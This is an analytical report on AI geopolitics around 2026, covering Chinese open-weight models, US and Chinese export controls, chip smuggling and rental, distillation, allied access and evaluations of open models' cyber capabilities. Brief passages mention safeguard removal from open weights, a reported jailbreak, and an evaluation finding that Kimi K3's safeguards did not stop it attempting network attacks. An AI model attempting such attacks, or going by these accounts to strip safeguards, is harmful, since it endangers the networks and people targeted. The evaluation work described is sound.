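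Open models may also affect how hard states compete. A participant in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, suggests that a government that had given up on catching the leader might invest heavily once an open release brought its researchers close. This is speculation, but it concerns the amount of effort each player makes on its own, which Mladenovic and colleagues hold fixed.

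### How Chinese developers took the open-weight lead

In 2024 American companies were prominent suppliers of open models. Meta released Llama 3 that April, two months after Google released a family of open models, according to Verdict's *Will US export curbs on proprietary AI models be effective?*. Both companies earned most of their money from other businesses. An AI practitioner interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) thought this was why they could afford to release open models, since a start-up has only its model to sell.

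Chinese start-ups have not followed that pattern. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish the weights of their leading models even though models are their main business. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Chinese companies were close behind the frontier and gave up revenue to win trust, users and brand recognition through openness. The leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, kept their best models closed. This is roughly what Mladenovic and colleagues would predict.

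Chip controls may have given Chinese developers another reason to publish their models' weights. A developer that cannot get enough advanced chips would struggle to host a model for customers around the world, but if it publishes the weights, those customers supply the chips. They can also keep their data on their own servers, which makes it easier to adopt a model from a company they do not trust. The link to chip controls is an inference, as the companies could have published the weights for the marketing value alone.

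By mid-2026 the strategy had won Chinese models many users abroad. They handled about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Alibaba's Qwen family had passed a billion downloads and was the basis for about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The OpenRouter figure overstates China's share of all AI use, because many customers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic buy from them directly, and download counts do not measure how often people run a model.

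In *Sovereignty by Download*, Rohozinski (2026) sees these releases as an instrument of Chinese foreign policy. Other countries can adapt the models to their own languages and run them without fear that an American president will change the terms. For example, researchers in Montreal trained a version of Qwen further on 20 African languages to create AfriqueQwen-14B. American restrictions make the models more appealing, and Rohozinski argues that each new chip control helps DeepSeek.

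China's government benefits from this influence, but that does not mean it designed the strategy. The companies had commercial reasons to open their models. In October 2026, Beijing also proposed rules that might make releasing them harder, which a government seeking the greatest possible influence abroad would have little reason to do.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

The US government had been considering restrictions of its own since 2025. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* cites an Axios report that officials discussed putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and ordering American companies that host Chinese models to meet security requirements and accept liability. The Commerce Department reportedly drafted rules in summer 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation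 blocked them. Supporters of restrictions regained influence after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

The United States may not need a formal ban on Chinese models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create just enough regulatory risk to make banks and other regulated companies avoid them. A source close to the government told Axios that officials were already using procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure. Zhou found that as of October 2026 the United States had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for distillation or open-weight releases.

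Supporters of restrictions point to possible hidden weaknesses in Chinese models and to the risks of open models in cyberattacks. But a US ban would not stop attackers elsewhere from downloading the weights. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only forces some users to find another route to it. A ban would also deprive American small businesses of a cheap option and leave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with fewer competitors.

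China could also restrict the same models. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds for models: 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings. The United States used the same training threshold in its abandoned control on model weights. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed two trillion parameters.

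Press accounts differ on how many models the draft would cover. Shivam describes the thresholds as separate from a rule on models trained with "important" Chinese data. The cyberspace regulator defines such data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the thresholds apply only to models trained on this data, so the draft would not cover a very large model trained without it.

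The draft would restrict open models less than a simple export ban. It exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and offers streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. If licences for new weights became hard to get, Chinese developers would have to rely more on hosted access, and Beijing could then cut off their foreign customers, as Washington cut off Anthropic's.

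The Chinese commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state groups. ChinaTalk suggests another motive, because in recent years the catalogue has mainly listed technologies that other countries depend on, such as rare-earth processing. The comment period ran until 15 November, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is using the registrations to decide what to license in the final version.

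### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Nvidia earns money from AI no matter who develops the models, so it gains little from restricting chip sales to American developers' rivals. It opposed the AI Diffusion Rule as soon as the Biden administration issued it in January 2025. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, said the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and covered technology already found in ordinary gaming computers, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*.

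At first, American companies were reluctant to ask for sales to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that when the Trump administration invited comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company proposed giving China access to leading American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then lobbied Trump personally to lift the ban on the H20, arguing that sales would keep China dependent on American chips.

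Trump lifted the ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China in July 2025. Security experts and former officials from his first administration wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the decision was "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's military and economic lead in AI. Lutnick defended the sales as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The remark angered Chinese officials, who told companies to avoid the H20, and Nvidia lost much of the business it had hoped to gain by getting the ban lifted.

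It is hard to tell how much the lobbying achieved. Phenomenal World credits Huang with persuading Trump, but some of the critics saw the H20 decision as a concession ahead of trade talks with China. Either explanation could also account for the approval of H200 sales in December 2025. BIS went against Nvidia's interests in November 2026, when it restricted rented computing power.

Diplomacy affected the timing of some controls. The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement that in 2024 Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, before the government required it to but a month after Commerce asked for its records. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed export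 restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Both sides of the argument can cite China's progress away from Nvidia. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei chips in 2027, as Huang warned would happen. Other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software for most training. Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* (2026) cites a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents, which found projects that rely on restricted Nvidia chips and are worth over $3 billion, including buildings and power supply. Huang's claim that Nvidia's market share in China fell to zero therefore does not mean that Chinese companies stopped using its chips.

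Nvidia has also signed open letters against restrictions on open-weight models. It could profit from Chinese models even without selling chips in China, because American businesses that download the models need hardware to run them. A closed-model developer would see those businesses as lost customers.

### Is national security a cover for commercial interest?

Companies' views on security often match their commercial interests. Nvidia argues that selling chips to China makes the United States safer, while Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors need those chips, argues for denying them to China. Anthropic also listed commercial competition among its reasons for excluding Chinese-owned customers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI and others of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would benefit them. Meta had an interest too, since such rules could have restricted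 its open models.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that security policy is vulnerable to commercial pressure because US officials never defined which military uses of AI they were trying to prevent, and used computing power as a proxy. Without a definition, nobody has to show that the danger stays under control when the rules change. The Commerce Department cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy when it dropped the Diffusion Rule, and it later allowed H200 sales in return for a share of the proceeds. Rules based on compute can also favour large companies, which can afford reporting and secure facilities that small laboratories cannot.

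This is better evidence about government decisions than about what companies believe. The security threat is also real in at least some cases. Two months after Anthropic announced its ownership ban, it disclosed the hacking campaign it attributed to a Chinese state group.

Firms' motives are easier to see when security and profit conflict. Anthropic gave up Chinese-owned customers, released the Mythos preview to only a small group, and accepted the loss of its Pentagon contract rather than drop two restrictions. A company that cared only about revenue would probably not have done all of this. But the first two decisions lost Anthropic less revenue than they seem to, because it was short of compute and could sell the capacity to others. They may also have helped its reputation with cautious business customers.

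Nvidia has made fewer comparable sacrifices. It stopped selling to Megaspeed during a federal investigation, when continuing would have been legally risky. But Huang may sincerely believe that Chinese dependence on American chips is good for the United States, and Nvidia's profit from this argument does not make it wrong.

Commercial interest therefore seems to explain which restrictions a company supports better than it explains whether the company thinks the danger is real. The closed developers' motives would be easier to test if the compute shortage ended. If they had idle servers and still turned away paying customers with Chinese owners, the security motive would be much harder to doubt.

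## What access can allies and smaller states count on?

Military allies of the United States get better access to advanced AI than its rivals do, but they usually get it later than Americans, and Washington has not guaranteed that they will keep it. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers left British, French and Japanese companies free to use Claude, but the US government's order of June 2026 cut them all off.

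### What alliance has brought

Britain has received the most privileged treatment, largely through testing. In July 2026, its AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain was also among the few countries that could initially evaluate Anthropic's Mythos, while EU institutions were still openly demanding access. Testing shows a government what an attacker could do with a model, but it does not give access to the hospitals and power companies that would have to defend themselves.

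Defence partnerships have also brought access. In April 2024 BIS dropped most licence requirements for dual-use exports to Britain and Australia, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact. A year later NATO bought its own version of the Pentagon's Maven system. But the June 2026 order made no exception for AUKUS partners or any other ally.

Access also follows alliances rather loosely. The Diffusion Rule would have put Poland, a NATO member, in its middle tier. Two of the five countries that now need licences for advanced chips under the November 2026 rule, Thailand and Brazil, are major non-NATO allies. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says Commerce may extend that rule to other countries. The United Arab Emirates has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, but it secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it has put about $148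 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Money and a willingness to accept conditions seem to matter at least as much as a treaty.

### What allies lost in June, and what they asked for

The order disrupted companies whose staff work in several countries. The customer that sued was Legion, a legal AI start-up whose developers in Canada had lost access, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. Mayer Brown explains that the exemption of 26 June covered the foreign staff of approved American organisations. A French engineer at one of them could therefore use Mythos 5 before a French ministry could.

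President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit in France that month, but RUSI reports that nothing conclusive came of it. The EU then tried to get a guarantee of access in exchange for joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains and critical minerals. *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that assured access to chips and models was the main request of Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, when he went to Washington to sign. He returned without even an informal promise. Europe's control of lithography did win the EU informal assurances that membership would not oblige it to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines.

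Reiners thinks the fear of an American "kill switch" is overblown. He believes officials reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak with the only tool they had, and that a government that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive options than shutting down its most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive, but a bank that loses its software has the same problem whether or not Washington meant to harm it. Diplomacy may also be less effective at preventing accidents than at preventing deliberate threats.

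Governments have since promised more self-reliance. In December 2026 Macron and the Dutch prime minister announced that eight companies, including ASML, Airbus, Siemens and the French developer Mistral, would work together on computing capacity, chip design and industrial models. The French presidency said the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European output by 2030–2035 (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). The estimate is of little use, because Macron conceded that the projects had no budgets or timelines yet (UNN, *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China*, 2026).

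Britain launched the £500 million investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026, two months before the order, and has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030.

### Why a promise of access is hard to believe

An ally needs access most in a crisis, which is also when the supplier has the strongest reasons to break its promise to provide it. Chips may be scarce, officials may fear leaks, and the supplier's own forces and companies will want to be served first. A provider that hosts the model can end access within hours, while the customer may need months or years to build a replacement.

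Commercial contracts offer little protection, since a provider cannot lawfully serve a customer its government has told it to exclude. Microsoft has promised European customers that it will go to court if any government orders it to suspend its services there. A lawsuit might eventually restore access, but Anthropic had to comply with the June order the same evening.

A country that doubts a supplier's promise of access has to pay for a fallback before it knows whether it will need one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a foreign model for a month would cost a country £1 billion, and that a domestic fallback costing £50 million a year would halve that loss. The fallback would save £500 million in an interruption, so it is worth buying if the chance of one in any year is above 10 per cent. The supplier would have to convince the country that the risk is below 10 per cent to discourage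 it from building its own system.

Foreign revenue gives suppliers some reason to keep their word. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their income abroad, though the June order shows that a government can override that interest. A promise is more convincing if the ally can retaliate, or if it already holds something the supplier cannot take back, such as chips or a copy of the weights.

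### The precedent of satellite navigation

The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and for years degraded the civilian signal so that enemies could not use it to guide weapons precisely. Civilian positions could be wrong by up to 100 metres. NATO forces could use the accurate, encrypted signal, but airlines and companies in allied countries had only the degraded one.

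President Bill Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal in May 2000. His government explained that it could now deny the signal in a particular region. European ministers approved their own system, Galileo, less than two years later, over objections from the Pentagon. A later president could have degraded the GPS signal again. In 2007 the United States decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the equipment for doing so. This was a much stronger commitment, because nobody could reverse it with an order, but by then Europe had already launched a test satellite.

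| System | Decision | Service | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS (Russia) | 2001 programme to restore a Soviet-era system that had shrunk to six or seven working satellites | Full constellation again in 2011 | $5 billion, 2001–2011 |
| Galileo (EU) | Approved in March 2002 | First services in December 2016 | €10 billion, 2007–2020, including a smaller system that corrects GPS |
| BeiDou (China) | Programme began in 1994 | Regional in 2012, global in 2020 | $10 billion |

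Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility alone of being denied GPS drove allies and rivals to build alternatives. Their argument is more convincing for Europe's Galileo than for Russia's GLONASS or China's BeiDou. Russia was restoring a military system that the Soviet Union had designed in the 1970s, and China would probably have wanted its own system whatever the United States promised. Even in Europe, Galileo's supporters also hoped for contracts and jobs.

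Still, Galileo improved Europe's bargaining position. In 2004 the United States stopped opposing the project and agreed with the EU on compatible signals, and ordinary phones can now use all four global navigation systems. Sovereign AI may not work out as well, because a frontier model can fall behind within months. Galileo took almost fifteen years to go from approval to first service, but it is a full substitute for GPS and its satellites last more than a decade.

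### What a dependent state can do

Many governments have begun to hedge by backing their own AI projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found government-backed projects in 67 countries. It counted 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024. Forty per cent of the countries have only one project. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, though CNAS warns that its totals mix announced plans with money already spent. Rohozinski contrasts the €109 billion that France announced in February 2025 with Canada's $2 billion over five years for domestic compute, but much of the French total was pledged by private and foreign investors.

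**Negotiated guarantees** cost little money but may require political concessions, as in the Emirates. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies ask for published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access ends. These terms would mainly help against hasty decisions like the one in June, and less against a government determined to break them. The EU's failure over Pax Silica suggests that even a large ally may not get such terms.

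**Domestic data centres for running models** protect a country against losing a hosted service. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of enough capacity for government and critical infrastructure at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Actual projects range from a $4.2 million computing centre for African researchers in Cape Town to a $3.54 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Bull and Schwarz Digits describe their planned cloud as entirely under European jurisdiction, with hardware that Bull makes in France (ITPro, *Bull and Schwarz Digits are teaming up to create a “Franco-German foundation”*). Like other national data centres, it would probably still need American chips to expand. Dechert says licensing delays can reduce a data centre's revenue and its value as collateral, which could make it more expensive to finance.

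Those data centres can run **open-weight models**, which no foreign government can switch off. The download is free, and adapting a model to a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars. Running the largest models is harder, and Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 chips working together. Users can remove the safeguards. The best open models are still weaker than closed ones at difficult cyber tasks, but much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code, does not need a frontier model. Future versions may not be open, and either Washington or Beijing could restrict distribution, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and regularly practise switching to these models.

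**Pooled regional projects** let small countries share the cost. The EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, which already has about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. Pooling also makes each country dependent on the other members. After Britain left the EU, it lost access to the encrypted government signal of Galileo, a system it had helped to pay for. Britain considered building its own system for an estimated £3–5 billion but gave up in 2020.

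Almost no country can **train a frontier model alone**. A one-gigawatt data centre costs close to $40 billion, and the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a country that spent $1 billion on a run in 2027 would have to spend nearly $6 billion in 2029 to keep up. Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A group of British companies that includes BAE Systems has nevertheless announced a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

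Weaker models are far cheaper to train from scratch. A South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom trained its A.X K1 model on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200s for about 73 days. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the training run would cost $5 million to $8 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. About two-fifths of the model projects in the CNAS index now train from scratch, but all of them are far behind the frontier.

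Models less capable than frontier ones can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss public model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version outperformed one of Meta's Llama models at this task. Späth argues that most states should aim for capability that is good enough for their needs and choose their dependencies carefully, since they cannot win the race between the United States and China. For most of them, the best value is probably a modest domestic data centre with stored copies of open-weight models, plus whatever guarantees of access to frontier models they can negotiate for the few tasks that need them.

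### Leakage and the pull of Chinese models

The United States has good reasons to limit the number of foreign users. Every additional organisation gives intruders more accounts and staff to target, and American agencies cannot vet a foreign company as easily as an American one. Tech Policy Press cites reporting that officials imposed the June order partly because they feared a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might distil it. That account has only one source.

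The form of access an ally could trust most is also the riskiest for the supplier. Suppliers prefer hosted accounts, which they can monitor and close. A copy of the weights in a foreign data centre would give the ally lasting access, but a thief could steal the whole model. The United States avoided this problem with GPS because it could stop degrading the signal worldwide and still jam it locally, whereas there is no comparable way to disable stolen weights.

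Hosted access on predictable terms would be a compromise. For instance, developers could keep serving allied cyber agencies and infrastructure operators while suspending access for everyone else.

Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that tight control could drive allies to China, and CEPA argues that the June ban made open models more attractive. Alibaba's Qwen was the basis of just one national model project before 2025, but it has since been used in several more, including projects in Thailand and the Emirates. The Emirati company G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released one of these, K2-Think, in September 2025, a few months after the agreement on the American-backed campus.

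These choices do not yet amount to a realignment. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose a base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, consensusdrift cautions against calling Qwen's growth a Chinese takeover. Several of the Qwen projects also began before the June order, so other reasons, such as price or quality, must explain them. Even a government that runs Qwen on its own servers would depend on Chinese developers for the next version.

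CNAS concludes that even America's closest allies will not accept full dependence on American AI. It recommends that Washington make access more predictable and help partners build their own capability with American technology. Reiners points out that the administration accepted a similar argument when it relaxed chip controls on China in 2025.

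## How fast do limits on access erode, and by what routes?

Limits on access weaken as the people they exclude find other ways to get the same capability. Smuggled, rented and domestically made chips undercut limits on hardware. Theft and open release defeat limits on model weights, and distillation gets around limits on hosted use. On general tests, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months, and the best open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. China has found it harder to overcome its shortage of computing power, which restricts how widely its companies can use the models they have.

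### Smuggled chips

Smuggling a chip defeats the export controls on it completely, because the chip can then be used to train or run any model. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025.

Epoch's researchers estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. First, they listed a dozen alleged cases of diverted exports, from a college student with six chips to schemes worth billions of dollars, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the diverted chips. The median estimate was 530,000. Second, they multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the quantity each handled in a year and got 700,000.

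The two results are close but not independent, since some of the same chips and press reports went into both. The detection rate is the weakest assumption. Epoch based it partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed it to vary from 10 to 80 per cent, so the final range is wide (290,000 to 1.6 million). CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but Epoch borrowed much of its dealer calculation from that work, so the two estimates do not confirm each other.

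Customs records offer a way to check for smuggling without relying on press reports. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons.

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the chips on Epoch's list. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China.

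The other is Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. According to the official record in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Commerce Department began its inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. Officials later inspected the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The authorities opened a criminal investigation in 2025, which the Justice Department now leads. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate. The two departments have promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

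The number of missing chips comes from Bloomberg's reporting, not from the government. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has shown publicly where they went, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

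### Rented chips

Renting chips abroad gets around limits on sales, and it gave Chinese companies access to newer chips than the United States would sell them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the underlying quantities as about 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027. The 2027 figure depends on whether Chinese companies can keep renting, which the November rule aims to prevent.

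Other estimates vary a good deal. In April 2026 ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third, but in November it rebuilt its model and lowered its estimate to about a fifth. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calculates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that reported rentals could add at least 60 per cent to China's compute in 2026. If IFP is right that rentals make up a quarter of the total, they add only a third to China's other compute.

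The numbers are uncertain because cloud companies don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the upper limit at about 9 million H100-equivalents. That is what remains of the 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025 after subtracting chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and chips reserved for leading American developers. Press reports of particular deals give a minimum of 670,000, which King thinks is much closer to the truth.

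Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that they supply 1.2 million H100-equivalents in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group all developed recent models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could only have rented or smuggled.

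Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants. This concentration makes rented compute much easier to cut off than smuggled compute. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies prefer sites outside the United States because Washington can gather intelligence more easily inside the country.

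### Home-made chips and looser rules

China's own chips would be the most lasting way around export controls, since no foreign government can withdraw them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. Huawei's output that year would exceed Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

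Even this supply depends partly on foreign parts. Epoch estimates that a third of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in from abroad, and half use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as all of China makes, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

A government can also weaken its own controls faster than smugglers do. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that recent changes to US rules cut the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. That reduction matches the step from the H20 to the H200. They also found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, the rule change equalled almost four years of progress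 in chip design.

### More efficient training

Better algorithms, data and training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. This erodes any limit that uses a fixed amount of computing power, even if nobody breaks the rules. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time until a developer with less compute can match an earlier model is

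t = ln(compute the earlier model used ÷ compute now available) ÷ ln(r).

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations. Another developer can match it with 10²⁵ operations after 2.1 years if r is 3, or after 1.3 years if r is 6.

The same formula shows how long a chip threshold might remain useful. Training with 10²⁶ operations takes 30,000 H100s about three months, so the 758 H100s that the November 2026 rule lets covered companies rent would need more than ten years. With threefold annual gains, after about 3.3 years those 758 chips could produce an equivalent model in three months. With sixfold gains, they could do so after about two years.

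The leading developer benefits from the same improvements. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect (more people can afford a given capability) from a performance effect (everyone gets more from the compute they already have). In the example with threefold gains, the second developer reaches the leader's old level after 2.1 years. By then the leader can do with 10²⁶ operations what would once have taken 10²⁷, so it still has a tenfold advantage.

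Whether efficiency gains defeat a restriction therefore depends on the danger the restriction addresses. If a certain level of model capability is enough to help a terrorist make a weapon, the access effect will eventually put that level within many people's reach, however far the leader advances. In a contest between two armed forces, their relative position may matter more, and efficiency gains that both sides share do little to change it. A leader that keeps its methods secret can pull further ahead, although researchers who change jobs can take methods with them, and others often rediscover a method once they know it works.

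### Distillation and theft

Distillation gets around limits on hosted use, and it partly makes up for scarce chips by replacing some compute-heavy experiments. Chinese developers have good reason to use it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which should put American models about 13 months ahead, Heffernan reports. IFP finds a lead of only 6.5 months and attributes the difference to distillation. But skilled staff, better methods and uncounted chips would also shorten the lead, so distillation's share may be smaller. ServerNews, reporting on the same research, describes distillation as one of the key factors.

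Anthropic credits Chinese developers' progress to talent, loopholes in the chip controls, and "large-scale distillation attacks" on American models. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants stricter controls, but it can also see suspicious traffic on its own servers that outsiders cannot. China's government denies the accusations.

A distilled model may not inherit all of the original's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's model is weak at the hardest cyberattacks. This would make sense if hosted models refuse dangerous requests, because a developer cannot learn much from refusals.

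Theft of weights is potentially the fastest route, since a thief gets the complete model at once and can remove its safeguards. It is also the route with the least public evidence. Estimates for chips draw on indictments and trade records, but a government that had stolen a frontier model would probably use it in secret, and the model would not appear in benchmark results. A stolen model also becomes outdated, so to stay level the thief would have to steal the next version too, or learn enough from the copy to improve it. Stealing weights becomes more attractive as other routes close, which ChinaTalk gives as a reason for American developers to tighten their security.

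### Open release and how researchers measure the lag

An open model cannot be withdrawn once it is released, so the lag between closed and open models gives defenders a limited time to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities without restrictions. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, treats this preparation time as one of the main reasons to measure the lag.

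To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers find the older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and count the months between their release dates. Epoch AI compares performance using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. AISI used its own cyber tests.

| Comparison | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
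| Open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and closed models | AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models | AISI, simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |

The AISI figures are for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that was the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at the time. On the short tasks, with five attempts at each, it matched closed models from February 2026, but on the simulated networks it only matched a closed model from November 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer of those tests. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

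These numbers show no clear trend. The gap in cyber skills has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate for general capability has risen slightly, from three months to four. Researchers also cannot calculate the lag behind a closed model until an open one catches up. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

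### The assessment of Kimi K3

The most detailed public comparison since then is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British institute and its American counterpart published on 23 July, a week after Moonshot introduced the model and before it released the weights.

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Chrome. A model earns credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program or reading its memory, and the final step is running the attacker's own code. The other test simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines.

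| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | About 76% |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The closed models' ExploitBench score comes from ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a newspaper report, so it is less reliable than the rest. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

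The evaluators called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, so their overall cyber score for the model rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. A real company would be harder to attack than the simulated network, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the end that its designers had built in.

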